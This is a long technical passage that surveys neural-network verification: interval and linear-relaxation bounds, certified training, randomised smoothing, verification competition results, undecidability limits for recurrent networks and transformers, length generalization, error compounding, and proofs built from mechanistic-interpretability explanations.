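| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Checking the first property took about 1.5 million case splits across 41 networks, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) conceivable on/off patterns of a single network. Proof time rises steeply with the size of the range. Around one test input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 could not alter the advice, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1, because a wider range allows more units to switch.

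Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. These included the property about strong turns that had timed out in 2017.

### Interval propagation

Much of this progress came from methods that first compute quick, loose bounds and consider separate cases only if the bounds are too loose. The simplest is interval propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for one layer:

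lower = W⁺ × (lower limits below) + W⁻ × (upper limits below) + b

upper = W⁺ × (upper limits below) + W⁻ × (lower limits below) + b

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights, with zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ the negative ones. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

For one weighted sum of the inputs, interval propagation gives the same exact answer as the one-step formula, but errors appear at the second step. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and two units both compute x. Their difference is always 0, but interval propagation uses only the range of each unit, [−1, 1], so it gives the difference a range of [−2, 2]. If two units in the next layer both compute this difference, and the pattern repeats, the range doubles at every layer. After ten layers it is [−1,024, 1,024], although the true value is still 0. Adding ReLUs does not prevent this if their offsets are large enough to keep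 them active.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw a similar effect in networks trained on handwritten digits. They split a more precise method across two graphics processors, which forced them to use intervals for some of the inner layers. The largest loss in a lower bound was negligible for a network with two layers, 5.6 for one with four and 792 for one with six.

The bounds can grow even when the network shrinks everything it receives. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which each step rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, shrinks it by 15%, and adds a new input of size at most ε. The true values never exceed about 4.7ε. But interval bounds must enclose each rotated box in a larger upright box, so they grow by a factor of about 1.2 per step and exceed 20,000ε after 50 steps. Using discs instead of boxes avoids this growth because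 rotating a disc doesn't change its shape.

### Linear relaxations and branch and bound

Interval propagation fails on the two copies of x because it discards how each value depends on the input. The CROWN method keeps this information by bounding every unit above and below with linear functions of the original input. Both copies then have x as both their lower and upper bound, so their difference is exactly 0.

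An unstable ReLU needs an approximation. If its input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any λ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

Suppose two units now both compute ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. Their difference is still 0, but intervals give [−1, 1]. The upper line for the first unit is (x + 1)/2, and with λ = 1/2 the lower line for the second is x/2, so the difference is at most 1/2. By symmetry it is at least −1/2. The relaxation halves the error, and splitting into cases removes the rest, because both units equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise.

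Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier computes relaxed bounds, and if they are too loose to decide the question, it splits on an unstable unit and bounds each half separately. It always reaches an answer given unlimited time, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, tunes λ separately for each unit by gradient ascent and handles thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that memory then becomes the limit, and that the tuned slopes take up more memory than the network's weights.

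### What these bounds cannot prove

Without case splits, solving the relaxations more exactly does not help much. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, unified the existing linear-programming relaxations in one framework and used more than 22 processor-years to solve the best relaxation within it exactly. The exact solutions did little to close the gap between the changes that verifiers could prove harmless and those that attacks showed to be harmful. The main limitation is therefore relaxing each ReLU separately, as the triangle of lines above does. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limitation with a tighter relaxation that treats a ReLU together with the individual inputs to its weighted sum. It also notes that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier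 than verifying the network.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a stronger limit on intervals in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. For any network that classifies only three points, there is a true property of the network around those points that interval propagation cannot prove. They also constructed sets of well-separated points that no network with one hidden layer can classify with the required robustness if that robustness must be proved using intervals alone.

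According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the universal approximation theorem extends to networks that intervals can verify. For any tolerance fixed in advance, there is a suitable network. Every network still has some true property that intervals cannot prove, but the two results are compatible because that property is chosen after the network. The networks in the theorem are also likely to be exponentially large.

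### Training networks that are easy to certify

How loose the bounds are depends on the weights, so engineers can train a network to have tighter bounds. Certified training uses interval bounds to compute the worst scores that any allowed change to a training image could produce, and includes the loss for those scores in the quantity that gradient descent minimises.

Researchers usually measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The results below come from a 2026 competition benchmark. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. Each colour value could change by up to the stated number of brightness levels out of 255.

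| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1 level | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
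| Tiny ImageNet, 1 level | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

These networks are much less accurate than an ordinary ResNet, which had reached 96% on CIFAR-10 by 2019. Some of the shortfall in certified accuracy comes from the verifier rather than the network. With changes of 2 levels, the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the narrower one's from 66.0% to 72.6%, so the wide network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

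### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers at all. To classify an input, it makes many copies, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the network gives that answer with probability p > 1/2. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change to the input of length less than

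σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where length means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard bell curve has probability p. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.58.

The proof works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Among all classifiers that give the answer with probability p, the most sensitive to a shift is a linear one, which divides the input space with a flat boundary. The bound is exact for this worst case, so it holds for a network of any depth, which can be no more sensitive.

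Sampling only estimates p, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image for 99.9% confidence. On ImageNet, their smoothed 50-layer ResNet had 67% accuracy and 49% certified accuracy for changes of length up to 0.5. A change of that length could move one colour value by half its range, but spread evenly over the whole image, it would move each value by only a third of a brightness level. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the network for every answer.

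### The 2026 competition

Verification researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

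The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG-16 benchmark. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the allowed changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole image, and a network is easy to verify if those changes switch few of its units on or off. On CIFAR-100 classifiers with fewer than 4 million weights, the same tool settled only 80% of the problems, though the easiest ones had been excluded.

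Transformers are harder to verify because straight lines approximate their attention layers poorly. In these layers, each token computes a score for every token it can draw on, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Each score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, and each attention weight depends on all the scores. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, and classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. For changes of one brightness level, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but the result cannot be confirmed on this benchmark because its designers had removed cases with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could pass unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

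In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) removed some of the slack in the bound by proving that, if each score can vary within its own interval, the worst case for K tokens is always one of K + 1 combinations of extreme scores, so a computer can find it quickly. In small attention models that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, this raised the share of images certified from 20% to 78% for changes of up to 0.03. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3% to 13%. Any tighter bound at this step has to use information about how the scores vary together, which is lost when each score is given a separate interval.

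Work on language models has not yet produced equally strong certificates. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the behaviour of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, under small changes to the lists of numbers that represent its input tokens. By their calibration, the changes are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so they do not cover replacing even one word. The end-to-end results also rely on an approximation error that they estimated by sampling and doubled for safety. *BlockCert* (2025) studies TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, but measures its errors on test prompts and does not claim a formal guarantee for all inputs.

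A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the competition, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the networks they check run with rounding, so results very close to a boundary can differ between machines. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

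### Stating the property

A verifier also needs a mathematical statement of what to prove. A limit such as "no colour value changes by more than two levels" is easy to write down, but it guarantees safety only for slight changes to chosen images, not for a new photograph of the same object. Changes in the physical world are harder to handle. In one competition benchmark that involves a moving camera, some properties allow the camera to move only a hundredth of a millimetre.

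Even in aviation, where the inputs are a few physical quantities, people can choose the wrong property. Reluplex found that 35 networks could give "clear of conflict" the worst score when the intruder was far away. The developers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Proving every property in the table still wouldn't show that following the advice prevents collisions, because that also depends on how the aircraft move.

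Language makes the difficulty much greater. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses small classifiers that detect, for example, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. Its designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a box may contain points that match no sentence and leave out rewordings that nobody generated. A proof therefore does not show that the classifier recognises every way of asking the question, and a counterexample may not correspond to anything a user could type.

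Nobody has a usable formal specification of "gives no harmful answer" for a general chatbot. It would have to cover every possible conversation and separate harmful text from harmless text, even though the same instructions can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another. A second network could classify the answers, but a proof would then show only that this classifier never labels an answer harmful, and the classifier would need its own specification.

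## Guarantees for recurrent networks and step-by-step generation

Verifiers entered in competitions check networks with a fixed number of layers. In a recurrent network or a language model, the number of steps depends on the length of the input or the answer, and it may have no limit. Without a limit, there are some questions about such networks that no general method can answer.

### Recurrent networks as computers

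Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks whose weights are exact fractions can run any computer program. Each unit in these networks applies a ReLU capped at 1, so σ(z) is 0 when z is negative, z when z is between 0 and 1, and 1 when z is larger.

The construction stores a whole stack of bits in one number. A stack is a list in which a program can read, add or remove only the top item. Each 0 becomes the digit 1 and each 1 becomes the digit 3 in a base-4 fraction, so the stack 1, 0, 1 is

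q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64

The top bit is σ(4q − 2), which is 1 here. Removing it gives 4q − 3 = 7/16, the code for 0, 1. Adding a bit divides q by 4 and then adds 1/4 or 3/4. With these digits, q is below 1/2 if the top bit is 0 and at least 3/4 if it is 1. Because of this gap, a continuous function such as σ can distinguish the two cases.

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer with unlimited memory. Two stacks can hold the contents of that memory, one for everything to the left of the machine's reading head and one for everything to the right. Siegelmann and Sontag used a recurrent network of 1,058 units to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The network took about four updates for each step of the machine.

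Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a program existed, one could write another that uses it to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. The same limit applies to recurrent networks, in that no algorithm can decide, for every network, whether a given unit will ever output 0 or whether the network will ever settle into a fixed state.

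The limit also affects recurrent language models, which may assign some of their probability to text that never ends. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) describes one that assigns less than 15% to all finite texts combined, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a recurrent language model assigns all its probability to finite texts.

### Rice's theorem

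In the early 1950s, Henry Rice extended Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, shows that a checker for such a property would solve the halting problem. For example, suppose a checker could correctly tell whether any given program has the property "never prints the word *attack*". For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w without printing anything and then prints "attack". The new program violates the property exactly if M stops on w, so the checker could be used to decide whether M stops, which is impossible.

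The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem does not rule out settling a particular case. A checker may also return "don't know", as verifiers do when they run out of time.

In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow suggests that trained networks are harder to check than ordinary software because people know less about how they work. People know how most well-designed programs work, or at least how they are supposed to work, but can mostly only look at a neural network's inputs and outputs. Rice's theorem cannot explain the difference, because it applies equally to ordinary software, which engineers sometimes prove correct.

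### Finite precision and bounded length

The stack construction needs numbers with unlimited digits. Each stored bit takes up two binary digits, so a 16-bit number can hold at most eight bits. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a recurrent network with D internal numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states, in this case at most 2^(kD). If the network receives no further input, it must eventually repeat a state, so a checker can follow it until then and answer any question about its long-run behaviour. But a network with 1,000 numbers of 16 bits has up to about 10^4,816 states, so this check can be impractical, just as a laptop's software can be hard to verify even though a laptop is also a finite automaton.

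A limit on the number of steps has a similar effect. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied a ReLU network only four units wide that receives its own output as its next input. They asked whether any starting point in a given box ever leads to a given region, which is the kind of property verifiers check for neural controllers that act repeatedly. The older construction did not settle this, because it works only for inputs that encode a stack, and almost every point in a box has invalid digits. Bournez and colleagues therefore used one of the four numbers as a flag that becomes positive, and stays positive, once the simulated machine reads an invalid digit.

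The table shows how hard it is to decide whether any allowed input leads to a given result. It includes transformers that read a text and accept or reject it, which Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) analysed in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*.

| Network | Limit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated four-unit-wide ReLU network | None on steps | Undecidable |
| Same | Number of steps, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
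| Same | Number of steps, written as that many marks | NP-complete |
| Transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of input length | None on length | Undecidable |
| Same | Input length, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| Same | Input length, written as that many marks | NP-complete |
| Fixed-precision transformer that attends to one position at a time | None on length | EXPSPACE-complete |

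How the step limit is written matters because difficulty is measured relative to the length of the question. Writing a limit of a million steps takes 20 digits in binary but a million marks in unary. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and EXPSPACE contains those it can solve with exponential memory. The hardest problems in either class have been proved to have no polynomial-time algorithm, while the corresponding claim for NP remains unproved.

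The last row comes from Bergsträßer and colleagues, who built transformers that can check an enormous count. The size of these transformers grows only polynomially with N, but the length of the shortest input they accept grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is about 10³⁰⁸ for N = 10. A checker that tries inputs in order of length would never reach an accepted input in practice.

### What written reasoning adds to a transformer

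A transformer reads all its input tokens in parallel, and its number of layers does not grow with the input length. If it must answer immediately, it can therefore compute only what threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines what changes if the transformer first writes intermediate tokens, which it can read as it produces later ones.

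Suppose a text describes n swaps among five cups, one of which hides a ball, and the task is to find where the ball ends up. Complexity theorists believe that no threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can do this for every n. A transformer that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to combine the previous position with the next swap, which a few layers can do.

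Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens. Conversely, a computer can simulate a transformer that reads an input of length n and writes t tokens in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Written tokens, for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what constant-depth threshold circuits can |
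| About log n | Still at most that |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can, and nothing that takes much more than n² steps |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer program can |

Merrill and Sabharwal gave a slightly looser limit for the second row. The tighter one appears in the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

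These results assume that the number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the total number of tokens. This assumption is mild in practice, since 20 bits are enough to number a million positions, but a model with fixed precision eventually has too few bits as the number of tokens grows. The positive results also need a modified normalisation step and an idealised form of attention that averages exactly over the highest-scoring positions. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, removed the need for idealised attention when written reasoning is unlimited. They simulated a machine that works by counting, using softmax attention with scores scaled by the logarithm of the length. To handle arbitrary texts, they had to give the model information about the distances between tokens.

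The claim that a transformer without written reasoning cannot track the cups depends on an unproved conjecture about threshold circuits. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), so does the claim that such a transformer cannot tell whether two points in a network of links are connected. The positive results don't depend on unproved conjectures, but they show only that suitable weights exist. The theorems on supervised intermediate steps prove, in special cases, that training finds such weights.

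The extra power makes verification harder. A transformer with no limit on how many tokens it generates can run any program, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

### From short inputs to long ones

The usual statistical guarantees do not cover inputs longer than any in training, because such inputs come from a different distribution. Experiments on longer inputs give mixed results. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. However, training on 30 digits was enough for them to succeed on 60.

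Ideally, a theorem would give a length N such that if a model is right on all inputs up to length N, it is right on all longer ones. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) studies an ideal learner that sees every string up to length N with its correct label and picks the simplest program that fits. The paper proves that N can be computed from the size of the true program exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two programs accept the same strings. With such an algorithm, one can go through all pairs of programs up to that size, find the shortest string on which each differing pair disagrees, and set N to the length of the longest of these strings. For finite automata with c states, N = 2c − 2 is enough.

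For transformers, theorists ask this question about C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, and compare weighted sums of such counts. It needs one layer of counting to check that a string has more a's than b's. It needs two to check that brackets balance and never nest more than four deep, because it must count opening and closing brackets at each position and then check that no position violates these conditions. Yang and colleagues rely on a proof that C-RASP programs accept exactly the same sets of strings as transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. In this equivalence, the number of counting layers in the program equals the number of layers in the transformer.

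Chen and colleagues proved that the required length N for one-layer programs grows at most as the square of the largest constant in the program. They also found a computable bound on N for some two-layer programs. Yang and colleagues proved that no computable bound exists for two-layer programs in general. N is finite for every program size, but it grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

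Their proof makes C-RASP multiply. Consider the string

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

without the spaces. It has two x's, three y's and six z's. A program can check by counting that the letters come in the right order, that at each y the z's outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and that at each Y the z's and Z's are equal in number. Every string that passes has as many z's as the number of x's times the number of y's. By joining such strings together, Yang and colleagues turned any system of polynomial equations into a two-layer program that accepts some string exactly if the system has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether such solutions exist. So no algorithm can decide whether a two-layer program accepts anything, and therefore none can decide whether two programs agree.

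The two papers are consistent because Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs lack constant offsets, such as the 4 in the nesting limit, and so cannot express that bracket rule.

If a transformer also rounds inside attention, it can count only up to a fixed threshold, and a computable bound exists. The bound is exponential in the size of the transformer, and Yang and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable in the worst case. For instance, a one-layer transformer with 16-bit precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 65,536 a's. On strings shorter than 65,536 symbols, it behaves just like a transformer that rejects everything.

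That example defeats a learner that must be right on every string. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, asked only for a low error rate on random strings. They represent the differences between the learned and true transformers as an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Let C be a bound on its longest chain of state changes and s the size of the alphabet. Each letter triggers a change with probability at least 1/s, unless the automaton has reached a final state. With N now the number of training strings and K their maximum length, the error on longer strings is at most proportional to

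1/(N × a), where a is the probability of at least C successes in K tries with chance 1/s each

With two letters and C = 15, the probability a is 1/32,768 for K = 15 and 0.57 for K = 30, so doubling the length reduces the number of strings needed nearly 19,000-fold. The paper's experiments also showed that longer strings can be a better use of a fixed number of training tokens. But the guarantee is of little use for real language models. The known limits on C grow exponentially with quantities such as the size of the alphabet, and a language model has tens of thousands of tokens. The theorem also assumes a learner that fits the data exactly, for example by guess and check, and does not cover one trained by gradient descent.

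### How errors build up over a sequence

A model that reads its own output can make one mistake and then face a situation that never occurred in training. Researchers have studied this most closely in imitation learning, where a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if the model disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by an amount of order εT².

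One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can affect. A car that leaves the road with probability 0.001 at each step and never returns spends an average of about five steps out of 100 off the road. If it always returned after one step, the average would be 0.1 steps. Ross and Bagnell gave a three-state example showing that T² growth can occur.

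Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this growth often disappears if one looks at whole demonstrations instead of single steps. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the usual bound for models with no training errors applies, with each whole demonstration counted as one example. Let p be the share of all demonstrations in which a model would depart from the expert somewhere. With M candidate models, one of which is the expert, any model that fits n independent demonstrations has, with probability 1 − δ,

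p ≤ (log M + log(1/δ))/n

If the total reward for a task is between 0 and R, the expected loss is at most R times p. This bound depends on the number of steps, T, only through R. It does not grow with T when R is fixed, as in a task that the model either completes or fails, but it grows in proportion to T if each step earns its own reward.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's εT² bound. If the model departs from the expert at just one step in a fraction p of demonstrations, then ε = p/T, so the bound is only pT.

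The result depends on using the same model at every step. With a separate model for each step, log M is proportional to T, so the factor of T returns. Foster and colleagues also proved that T² growth is unavoidable in general for experts who act partly at random and earn a reward at each step, unless a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes holds. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the loss. Length also made little difference in text generation, although those results were less clear.

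According to a popular argument, a language model is almost certain to make a mistake in a long enough answer. If each token has probability e of being wrong, an answer of T tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^T, which shrinks to zero as T grows. For e = 0.01 and T = 1,000, that probability is about 0.004%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model gets every token wrong on 10% of questions and every token right on the rest. Its error rate per token is 10%, so the formula predicts it will get 0.003% of 100-token answers right, but it gets 90% right at any length.

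The formula also assumes that the model never corrects an error. If a line of reasoning goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, and the model corrects a mistake with probability 0.2 at each later step, the reasoning is correct about 95% of the time, however long it runs.

Some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, end a task. If the chance of such a mistake is at least e at every step the model reaches, the probability of success over T steps is at most (1 − e)^T, whether or not the errors are independent. To complete 10,000 such steps with 90% reliability, the model would need an average error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

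## Turning an explanation of a network into a proof or an estimate

The verifiers in the 2026 competition don't need to know what a network is doing. Someone who knew which algorithm the network had learned might be able to skip much of their work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to test explanations of networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out a network's algorithm from its weights, and it usually produces a verbal description that is hard to grade. Gross and colleagues argued that an accurate description should lead to a proof of the network's accuracy that takes far less computation than trying every input. A long proof or a weak bound is then a sign that the description is incomplete.

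### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer and no ReLUs to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starts, and on average the copies were right on 99.92% of inputs. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all and measure how far the accuracy guaranteed by a shorter proof falls below the true accuracy.

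The attention layer scores each of the four numbers and averages four vectors, one per number, using attention weights computed from the scores. All the trained networks use this layer in the same way. Each increase of 1 in a number raises its score by about 1.24, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40 and almost 500 times as much as 36. Each number's vector favours that number as the answer, so the network mostly attends to the largest number and copies it. Near-ties are harder; with one 41 and three 40s, the 41 gets only about 53% of the attention.

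Gross and colleagues checked the description numerically. The score depends only on the number being scored and the last number in the input, so all the scores fit in a 64 by 64 table. If the last number made no difference, every row would be the same and a single pattern would describe the whole table. In the trained networks, the strongest pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next.

### Three lengths of proof

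The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion, and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. For the input 20, 7, 50, 31, the network is right if 50 scores higher than every other answer. Multiplying the difference between two answers' scores by a positive number doesn't change which is higher, and the right multiplier turns the difference into a sum with one term for each input number. Apart from small effects of the order of the numbers, the sum for 20, 7, 50, 31 is exactly halfway between the sums for 20, 20, 50, 31 and 7, 7, 50, 31. If the network is right on both of these, it is right on the original. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the least favourable order for each. The number of cases grows as the cube of the vocabulary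 size, so Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

Subcubic proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. They rely on more of the description, for example that numbers well below the largest get very little attention. The proof can then treat all of them alike, as if each did as much harm as the worst one. Dealing with two numbers at a time saves computation but can wreck the bound, as a small example shows. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where

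f = −y and g = y + z

with y between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 0.1. The true minimum is 0, because y cancels. Minimising the two parts separately gives −10, because the first part uses y = 10 and the second uses y = 0. The remedy is to move the average of g over z, which is y + 0.05, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.05, the second is z − 0.05, and the separate minima add up to the correct answer of 0. In the subcubic proof, this trick raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

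| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Subcubic, with a simplified score table | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Subcubic, with two simplified tables | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |

The last column is Gross and colleagues' measure of how much of the network a proof leaves unexplained. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary list of 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. Across the 102 proof strategies they tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose score table was closer to a single pattern. Both trends support the idea that short proofs need accurate explanations, though the second is noisy and accounted for at most 41% of the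 variation between networks.

Replacing a cubic proof with a subcubic one isn't worthwhile here, because it cuts the computation by a factor of only about 16 and lowers the proven accuracy by 25 percentage points. The saving would matter much more for a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, where there are about 10¹⁴ combinations of three tokens but only 2.5 billion combinations of two.

### Compounding structureless errors

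The score table is the product of four matrices, each close to a single pattern plus a small remainder. Approximating the finished table works well because its remainder is tiny. Approximating each matrix first and avoiding the full multiplication would take less computation. But the explanation doesn't cover how the four remainders interact, so the proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became vacuous.

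Suppose each step of a network adds up 100 unexplained terms of equal size whose signs look random. Most of them cancel, so the total is typically about 10 times the size of one term. A proof that uses only the size of the terms has to allow for a total 100 times that size, so its bound is 10 times too large after one step. This factor multiplies at each step, which makes the bound 10,000 times too large after four steps and 10²⁰ times too large after 20. Interval propagation loses precision with depth for a similar reason.

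Explaining the remainders would solve the problem, but they may have no explanation. Errors that look random usually cancel because nothing makes them all push in the same direction, and a short proof can't be based on the absence of a cause. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks. They suggest accepting guarantees about typical behaviour where a worst-case proof is infeasible.

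### Modular addition and group operations

The largest-number network has no ReLUs, which are the hardest part of most networks to summarise. In a 2024 follow-up, Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and Jason Gross studied transformers that learn modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. They found that the ReLU layer approximates an integral of trigonometric functions, with each unit supplying the area of one rectangle under the curve. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such a sum, so a proof can bound what the layer does in time proportional to the layer's number of weights, without running it on every pair of inputs. The errors in this case don't compound, because they have structure.

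Another 2024 paper, by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross, dealt with networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Its proof ran about three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Earlier papers' explanations of such networks had seemed convincing but yielded no useful bound, so the test does catch incomplete explanations. However, a threefold speedup is small, and the task had only 14,400 possible inputs.

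### From proofs to estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the largest-number project, has since moved from proofs to estimates. An early example is Gabriel Wu's note *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), on a similar network. Wu looks for a reasonable estimate of the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer, whereas Gross and colleagues wanted a guaranteed minimum.

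An estimate may assume that unexplained terms are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC called this the presumption of independence in 2022. In the example with 100 random-looking terms, the estimate of the total's size is 10 at the first step and stays about right at every later step. Unlike a correct proof, an estimate can be wrong.

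ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows deductively from the network's structure. Averaging the network's outputs on random inputs is not mechanistic, because it assumes that the untried inputs resemble the tried ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that reads n bits. Suppose a crude analysis gives an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs tried. Sampling then gives an estimate of about 1. The mechanistic estimate rises only to 100/2ⁿ, because without an explanation for the hundred results, a mechanistic method cannot extend them to other inputs.

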